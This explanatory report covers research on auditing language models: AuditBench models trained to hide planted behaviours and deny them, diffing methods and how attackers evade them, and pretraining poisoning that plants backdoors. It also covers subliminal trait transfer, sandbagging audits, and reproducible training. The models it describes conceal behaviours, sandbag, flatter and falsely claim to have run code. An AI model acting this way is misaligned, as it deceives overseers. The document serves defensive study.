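Auditors have to rely on software to examine most of the pretraining text. An exact search covers all of it in seconds, but finds a source only if the auditor already knows what to look for and the text has not been reworded. Classifiers can label every document, as Ai2's did for topic and quality, but their analysis is superficial. In its privacy filter, Ai2 showed one model only the first page of each PDF and another only the first 5,000 characters.

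Auditors can find problems that nobody thought to search for by reading a random sample of the data, provided the problems are common. An auditor who reads 3,000 random documents has a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one document in 1,000. That would take one person about six weeks if the documents were as long as OLMo 2's on average. But a problem that affects one in 1,000 of Olmo 3's 1.26 billion documents affects more than a million of them.

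Random sampling usually misses rare material. If someone had planted 100 documents in Olmo 3's data, a random sample of 5.68 million documents, the number the Georgia Tech team scored, would include at least one of them only about 36% of the time. The auditor would then have to recognise it, and harmful training text doesn't always look harmful.

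## AuditBench: finding hidden behaviours from the weights

An auditor who can't search the training data can still look for hidden behaviours by questioning the model, inspecting its internals or comparing it with another model. To measure how well these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, which a team led from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme released in February 2026. Each has one planted behaviour and will usually deny it.

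### Planting the behaviours

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Of the 14 behaviours, a few, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with certain topics or users. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and one gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

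The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. This second method included no demonstrations, but the model began to act as the documents described.

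Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51%. The team therefore used an automated attacker to draw confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite those answers so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. One treatment trained the 70-billion-weight models on the rewritten answers. A stronger one, called KTO, also trained them on the original confessions, marked as bad examples. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1% and 2% respectively.

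### What an AI investigator found

The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model and set its instructions, which is roughly what most commercial services allow. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool set.

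| Tools added to ordinary chat | What they require | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated program that runs test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | Control of the raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | Control of the raw text | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | Control of the raw text | 53.2% |
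| Text completion in batches | Control of the raw text | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. These methods can reveal a behaviour by taking the model out of the role in which it learned to hide it. For example, when the investigator had the model that praises Anthropic researchers write the user's messages, the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then posed as one and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

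The same tools did not help when they ran one prompt at a time, partly because the investigator hardly used them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The tools did help when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results.

Researchers call these tools "black-box" because they don't look at the model's internals. An auditor may still need the weights to use them, since a company's service may not let outsiders feed the model raw text. Some of the improvement from 35.5% to 58% is therefore a benefit of open weights.

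White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, did less well. They include sparse autoencoders, which split the activity into labelled features, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activity in words. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the matching transcript-trained models, and on the KTO models they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. They could still make a large difference on a particular behaviour. The investigator identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, compared with 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles.

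The investigator was partly to blame. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed up on these false claims. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems, which were relevant, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

Better tools have since raised the white-box results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved honesty-steering tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in document-trained models, against 35% to 39% for the original tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes any of them describe its own behaviours. With the add-on, the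 investigator succeeded on the AuditBench models 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box one. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the data for their KTO models, retrained them and repeated every experiment, and their corrected figure for the best tool is 58%.

How the team trained in a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder concealment, and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. Batches of text completions revealed over 80% of the behaviours in document-trained models, probably because continuing plain text matches the format those models learned from. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.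 An auditor of a real release doesn't know which of these groups the model resembles.

### Perplexity differencing

A separate group of researchers later did better on the benchmark with a simpler method. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model to do something in one context usually makes it slightly more likely to do the same thing everywhere. If the model writes enough text on no particular topic, the behaviour should appear in some of it. Those passages are hard to pick out from thousands of ordinary ones, so the group finds them by comparing the model with another one.

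1. Take about 10,000 openings from ordinary web pages, code or similar text, each only three tokens long.

2. Have the audited model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the likeliest next token. The opening can stand alone or serve as the start of a reply to a user who has written "Tell me anything."

3. Measure how predictable each continuation is to the audited model, and then to a reference model.

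4. Sort the continuations by the difference, and read the top 100 or so.

The measure of predictability is called perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as for a fair coin toss. A perplexity of 10 means it was the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

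Suppose the audited model has a hidden dislike of AI regulation and writes three continuations, each four tokens long. The numbers here are invented.

| Continuation | Token probabilities, audited model | Perplexity | Token probabilities, reference model | Perplexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copyright notice | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| A remark about the weather | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
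| A complaint about regulators | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.05, 0.04 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

If the auditor sorted by the audited model's perplexity alone, the copyright notice would come first, because every model predicts stock phrases easily. Comparing with the reference model's perplexity removes it from the top. The complaint then ranks first because the audited model predicts it easily and the reference model doesn't.

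The method takes little compute, because each set of openings produces at most a million tokens of text. When the AuditBench investigator could read the top-ranked continuations, its average detection rate was 0.73, about double the rate with chat alone. It found nearly all the hidden behaviours in document-trained models. The group also tried the method on 76 models from AuditBench and other projects, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and found revealing text for the vast majority. Some of these models had back doors that make them produce a fixed sentence when a secret trigger appears. That sentence typically ranked first even though nobody had supplied the trigger.

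The obvious reference is the model before the planted training, which for AuditBench is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Researchers often call this the "base", but "parent" is clearer because it is a finished chat model, not one fresh from pretraining. The group also tried Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which has a tenth as many weights and comes from an unrelated family, and it worked nearly as well. Auditors can therefore still do this kind of search when a developer publishes only the final weights, because they can use another developer's model as the reference.

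But auditors who use an unrelated model for comparison can't determine whether a behaviour came from pretraining or post-training, as they could with the model's own earlier versions. The group compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, with its published base model. Passages about Chinese law and politics ranked high, including a refusal that cited Chinese regulations. These passages were much less likely under the base model, so post-training probably strengthened the behaviour. The same comparison on other Qwen models showed no such pattern. An auditor could try it on DeepSeek-R1, whose base model is public, but not on Kimi K2.5, whose base model isn't.

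### Other comparisons with a parent model

Most other ways of comparing models depend more heavily on the parent.

Some methods examine the model's internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and its parent on random web text, averaged the difference in their activity over the first five tokens, and translated the result into words. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary" even when the text was unrelated to food. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only question the model and its parent, up to 50 times, did so in 39%.

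In a smaller test, Minder and colleagues replaced the parent with the pretrained base model. The comparison then included all the ordinary post-training in addition to the planted behaviour, but the agent did about as well. A published base model is therefore valuable to an auditor even when the developer keeps every later checkpoint private.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores the two models give to each possible next token, and count which tokens the fine-tuned model favours most often. On a model with dozens of planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them. The method doesn't need access to the models' internals, but both models must divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most unrelated reference models.

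A more elaborate approach is to train a small add-on that makes the parent imitate the suspect model. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, made the add-on too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly picked up the strongest one. When the suspect model had a concealed preference for Fanta, Petri detected the preference in 33% of its sessions with that model and in every session with the imitation. For a model with a concealed preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%.

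An attacker who expects a particular comparison can evade it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on the same back-doored models, with the parent model available throughout. The best method compared weights, and in 11 of 12 settings it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten. When the attacker also trained the model to match its parent on ordinary prompts, methods that compare outputs or internal activity largely failed, but comparing weights still worked. Shuffling the model's internal units defeated the weight comparison but not the other methods, and no method withstood both tricks.

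Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrases, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger, ranked it as highly in these controls as in the back-doored models. Comparing a model with its parent shows what changed, but the auditor still has to work out whether the change is a back door or harmless.

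Researchers are trying to reduce auditors' dependence on a parent model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internals of models with different designs, which could let auditors use an unrelated model for more than comparing perplexity. The internals may not matter much when auditors only compare behaviour. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences between two models worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

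### Planted behaviours and real ones

All these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually by briefly training them on a single theme, which leaves unusually clear traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, their agent could no longer identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models in seven different ways, and matched how strongly the finished models showed them. The behaviours were often hardest to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original post-training data, which they could do only because Ai2 publishes it. Behaviours were also harder to find in models that had learned them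 from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified them in 16.3% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models. All the models had only about a billion weights, so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the strongest results generally needed a reference model, and noted that many real frontier models don't have a natural one.

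The leaks that perplexity differencing relies on may be a flaw in the test models too. The method's inventors say that a deliberately deceptive future model probably wouldn't reveal its hidden behaviour in replies to random openings, and that finding nothing doesn't prove a model has none. AuditBench is also easier than a real audit because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows this. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour that isn't there.

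Some evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allowed only a small random share of the trainable numbers to change. They reasoned that a model that already has the behaviour needs only a small change to show it openly. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, though only a large search had found the prompts that cause this. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the trainable numbers change, the model reached 64% of the level it showed after unrestricted fine-tuning. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in this model, the figure was zero. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their parent. However,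 the auditor must have a behaviour in mind, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, has been the hardest case. A model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills may look safe. Perplexity differencing revealed no sandbagging in the models that the UK AI Security Institute had built to study it. In one, it found only a tendency to use double negatives, which the builders had added as a distraction. When the institute gave five models, some of them sandbagging, to a team of its own auditors, the team classified one correctly, or two when it could also train the models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

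The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues gave a weak signal on the same institute's models. With it attached, the two sandbagging models described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, versus 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging.

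## Poisoned documents and subliminal learning: what reading the data can miss

An auditor with the full training data can search it for the cause of a behaviour, instead of working back from the weights as the AuditBench investigator had to. This only helps if the auditor can find the responsible text and recognise it. Finding it is hard because a few hundred documents among millions can be enough to plant a backdoor. Recognising it may be impossible when another model wrote the text. Researchers have passed a preference for owls from one model to another by training the second on lists of numbers the first had generated.

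### How many documents a back door needs

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran every combination three times.

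The poisoned documents created a simple back door, so that the model writes gibberish after a particular phrase but otherwise behaves normally. The team measured the damage as a rise in perplexity and counted a rise above 50 as success. With 250 documents, the rise ended above 200 in models of all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

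Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a back door that makes a model switch from English to German. They tested it by resuming Pythia's training from its halfway point, which they could do because EleutherAI had published the code and intermediate checkpoints. When they fine-tuned a Llama model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

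### The odds of drawing one

Suppose an auditor has the 13-billion-weight model's training data and reads documents at random. If clean documents are as long as OLMo 2's, about 1,440 tokens on average, the data holds about 180 million of them. For an auditor who reads n documents out of N,

chance of seeing at least one poisoned document = 1 − (1 − n/N)^250

| Documents read | Chance of seeing at least one | Time for one reader |
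|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.4% | Six weeks |
| 100,000 | 13% | Three and a half years |
| 2.2 million | 95% | About 80 years |

An auditor has to read about 1.2% of the data for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document, whatever the size of the corpus. In Olmo 3's 1.26 billion documents, that would be 15 million. The auditor has to read more as the corpus grows, but the attacker doesn't need to add more poisoned documents.

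Reading documents at random is a poor way to find this particular poison, though. Software can scan every document for passages that turn into nonsense, and an auditor who has worked out the trigger phrase from the weights could find all 250 documents with an exact search. Both methods need the full dataset, so a partial release like NVIDIA's isn't enough.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

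A poisoned document doesn't have to contain gibberish, which is easy to spot. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. Their back door made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. Documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact, generally worked better than examples of an assistant obeying the trigger.

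In their main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. An auditor who read 3,000 random documents would probably come across about 20 poisoned ones, but might well not recognize any of them because they would look like forum answers or software notes. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly all such documents to be useful. Software might still detect that so many unrelated pages give the same web address.

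Ordinary tests of the finished model would not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger.

### Whether post-training removes the poison

The back doors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive post-training. They caution that they used smaller models and only supervised fine-tuning, and that other researchers had found back doors persisting in larger models.

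Hu and colleagues' back doors survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. When the trigger was a phrase that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's figure was 10.5%. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%, in a single training run.

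Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted opinions rather than commands, such as a preference for one carmaker over its rival. At the highest dose, this moved a 1.3-billion-weight base model 19 points towards the favoured company, but only 2.6 remained after clean fine-tuning. A model one-twentieth the size moved 18.6 points and kept 7.4. The effect of scale is still unsettled, because an opinion about cars may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger, and none of these models is close in size to the ones people use.

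An auditor should therefore test both the base model and the finished one, if the developer publishes both. The bias that Graf and colleagues studied was strongest in the base model, while the back door that Hu and colleagues studied hardly showed there and emerged only after fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an assistant.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They simulated the attack on archived web pages and ran the result through the filters that Ai2 published with Olmo 3's data. About 0.13% of pages could carry planted text into the final dataset, twice Wikipedia's share. Publishing the filters made this estimate possible, but it also lets attackers check their text before posting it. This is a fair argument against publishing a data pipeline, although Graf and colleagues did not measure how much publication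 would help an attacker. One of their remedies is to compare copies of the same page from different dates, which outsiders could also do if the published data includes each page's address.

### A trait passed on through numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. A "student" model trained on the harmless-looking output of a "teacher" model picks up the teacher's traits. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

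1. Give the teacher standing instructions saying that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instructions about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that students in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Students also became broadly misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher. The researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, but this did not help because the misalignment did not depend on them.

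Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary language. They had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that loved a particular animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. When the teacher loved dolphins, a student built on the same model chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase for eagles was 11 points. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Even when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, its student chose dolphins 18 points more often.

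The team looked for words that might identify the dolphin teacher. One candidate, "wave", appeared five times in that teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, but every use made sense in context, as in a description of sound. The team did not have people check the paraphrases, so both filters may have missed a subtle difference in meaning.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem, summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

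A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model answers number questions with a + b and questions about owls with b alone. Training the teacher to like owls raises its b to 0.1, which also raises its number answers to 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 too, and trains only on those number answers. Each training step changes a and b equally, because they affect the answer equally, so both end at 0.05. The student's number answers now match the teacher's, and its liking for owls has risen to 0.05 although it never trained on questions about owls.

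For a model with many weights, let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how each weight affects each answer in the training data. The trait shifts the teacher's answers by Jd. A student that takes one step of size η to reduce its squared error changes its weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

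This is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves closer unless the trait didn't change the answers. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its J is different. This fits the experiments, where transfer was reliable only between models that shared a starting point.

The theorem covers a single tiny training step and doesn't predict how far the student moves. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps on sampled text, which may be why preferences for some animals transfer strongly and others don't.

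### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues think that subliminal learning is largely a side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. They varied the size of the add-on and found that transfer peaked at an intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. A Qwen model fine-tuned on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, up from 9% before fine-tuning, but in only 13% when given no instructions.

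Their objection gives a developer that trains all its weights less reason to worry, but it doesn't rule out the danger. They could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the effect is strongest, because OpenAI doesn't say how it trains. They also found no transfer in Llama 3.1 when the training data was numbers, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model picked up a preference for tigers from paraphrased text. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student agent inherited its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe behaviour that the researchers had filtered by keyword.

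Transferring hidden attitudes may not require a shared starting model either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred them between unrelated model families, and none of the data filters they tried prevented it.

Developers can reduce the transfer during training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student for drifting from its starting model, and gradually reduced the penalty as training went on. Across five open-weight models trained on a teacher's mathematics answers, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the target animal from 3.3 points to 0.9. On average, the students kept nearly all their gains in mathematics, though one Llama model lost about 7 points of its gain. The method doesn't require anyone to know the trait in advance. The researchers also tried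 paraphrasing the prompts in the data, but this often failed.

### When the data's origin matters more than its content

Poisoned documents stay in a published dataset, so someone who discovers a trigger years later can still search for them. An auditor can't detect the teacher's preference for owls by reading the numbers it generated, but an auditor who knows which model wrote them can ask that model about its favourite animal. Gisler and colleagues likewise recommend tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that produced it.

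DeepSeek-R1 and the intermediate model that wrote most of its fine-tuning examples were both trained from V3-Base, so teacher and student shared a starting point. If the teacher had an unwanted trait, R1 might have acquired it even from answers that had been checked for correctness. Publishing those answers might not reveal the trait, but releasing the withheld teacher checkpoint would let auditors test for it directly. The shared starting point is less of a concern for Olmo 3, because other companies' models wrote much of its synthetic text.

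A useful lineage record would include the instructions that the developer gave the teacher, as well as the teacher's name. In the animal experiments, the teacher was an ordinary model with an extra paragraph of instructions, and anyone who tested the model without that paragraph would find nothing unusual.

The way someone selects data can also introduce a bias. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small OLMo model scored 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers kept the 25,000 pairs whose "better" answer gained most in score when the model was instructed to be, for example, sycophantic. Training on that selection made other models more sycophantic, including models unrelated to the OLMo model. A record of only who wrote the answers would not reveal this bias. Publishing the larger pool alongside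 the selection, as Ai2 does for Olmo 3's pretraining data, lets outsiders look for a pattern in what the developer kept.

Using only the selected data, the same researchers ran an automated search that recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait. Software may therefore detect some traits that readers can't, at least when someone has planted them strongly.

Egan and colleagues' method also doesn't require knowing the trait, but an outsider needs the starting model and has to know which datasets came from the same teacher. They fine-tune copies of the starting model on several of those datasets and compare the resulting changes in weights. The datasets teach different skills, but the trait adds nearly the same change each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary around it, the method estimates the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, which gives less weight to changes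 that vary between datasets. Pushing the model far in that direction made it bring up the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations. The calculation always produces some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it represents a trait.

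## Open-1B: a training run that outsiders can recompute

Anyone who searches published training data for poisoned documents or a particular teacher model's output has to assume that the developer trained on that data and nothing else. Even with Olmo 3, outsiders can't show that the published text produced the weights. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small model whose pretraining anyone can repeat, one step at a time, and get exactly the same numbers. The idea comes from software, where developers have spent more than ten years trying to make compiled programs reproducible in the same way.

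### Why software developers rebuild programs

Most people who use free software install compiled files that somebody else built. Reading the source code doesn't tell them whether those files came from it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how someone could hide a back door in compiled software. Suppose they alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. They also make it add both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. They can then delete every trace of this from the compiler's source code. The source of both programs will look normal, but each new compiler will still plant the back door, because people build new compilers with old ones.

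The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later worked out a way to check a suspect compiler for tampering. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, it should match that second result bit for bit. This works only if compiling the same source always produces the same file, and ordinary build tools often fail at that because they write the time or folder names into their output.

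A reproducible build has none of these variations, so several people can rebuild a program and compare hashes. If one hash differs, somebody may have interfered with the build. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, gives the example of SolarWinds, whose network-management software went out to thousands of customers in 2020 with malicious code that intruders had inserted during the build. He adds that the records needed for a rebuild are useful in themselves, because they show whether a tool now known to be compromised was used in the build.

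Someone using the name Jia Tan put a back door in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, after spending about two years earning the trust of its maintainer. In early 2024 they hid malicious code in files that looked like test data, and put the script that activated it in the release archives that Linux distributions download but not in the project's public code repository. The code would have let its author take over machines through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because his SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

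Reproducible builds alone would not have caught this. Debian built its xz package from the release archive, so anyone who rebuilt the package from the same archive would have got the same file, including the back door. To find it, they would also have had to build from the public repository and investigate why the results differed. Such differences are hard to interpret because release archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes a new tool, tested on 2,984 Python packages, that traces each release back to the repository version it came from.

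Debian is close to complete reproducibility. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that in May 2026 volunteers who rebuilt the packages for its next release got identical files for 97.2% of those made for 64-bit PCs and 98.3% of those that are the same on every kind of machine. In separate test builds, where Reproducible Builds deliberately varies the conditions, the PC figure is 95.4%. Contributors fixed more than 4,300 faults to get this far. Also in May, Debian's release managers began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Levsen notes that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

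Other software is much less reproducible. Reproducible Builds reports a study of 12,180 releases of popular packages for Python, the language of most AI training code, in which two automatic rebuilding tools produced byte-for-byte matches only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. Software also gets harder to rebuild as it ages. Of 18,904 Android app versions that had once rebuilt identically, researchers could still build only 83%, mainly because other software they depended on had gone missing.

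### Why training doesn't repeat exactly

When a program fails to rebuild identically, the cause is often a timestamp, which a developer can remove. Training has a more basic problem because computers round numbers as they add them.

A computer stores most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, a common format, keeps about 16. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

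(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

In the second line, −10^16 + 1 is −9,999,999,999,999,999. Double precision can hold only even whole numbers at that size, so the computer rounds the result back to −10^16, and the 1 disappears.

Training consists largely of computing long sums, usually in formats with far fewer digits than double precision. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, split each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the chip's design. The results differ only in their last digits, but each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the differences build up. Two people who follow the same recipe on different machines therefore finish with different weights, and the mismatch doesn't show whether one of them cheated.

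Besides the order of addition, results can differ because chips can calculate a × b + c in one operation that rounds once, or in two that each round. For example, on a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if the computer rounds only at the end, but 0.01 if it first rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61. Some chips also treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, while others keep them.

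Random numbers are another cause. Training code uses them to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, and a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed, or starting number. The order of the data usually depends on the cluster as well. With 64 GPUs instead of 48, the software typically distributes the documents differently, so the model sees them in another order.

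Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", which makes a calculation give the same result every time on the same machine. An auditor using a different machine needs the results to match across both machines, which this mode doesn't guarantee.

### How Gensyn made the run repeatable

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. The text came from four public collections. About 80% of it was web pages, and the rest was code, mathematics and science.

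Gensyn does the arithmetic with its own library, RepOps, which carries out every sum in the same order on every supported chip. Where chips behave differently, RepOps matches the least capable one. Apple's GPUs, for instance, discard numbers very close to zero, so RepOps discards them on every chip. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on which chip does the calculation or how the work is divided.

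Gensyn also did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit whole numbers. A computer can add whole numbers without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result and the chip can use its fastest circuits. On a single machine, this ran about 1.8 times as fast as RepOps' 16-bit floating-point version.

The order of the data depends only on the seed, which is 42:

1. One random sequence chooses which of the four collections supplies the next document.

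2. Others shuffle the files within each collection and the documents within each file.

3. The software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens.

4. Each GPU takes the windows whose numbers fall to it, as players take cards from a dealt pack.

Changing the number of GPUs would change which chips load which windows, but each step would still use the same windows. Gensyn published a mix of about 450 billion tokens and trained on 400 billion of them. Anyone can use the seed to work out which documents the model saw at each step.

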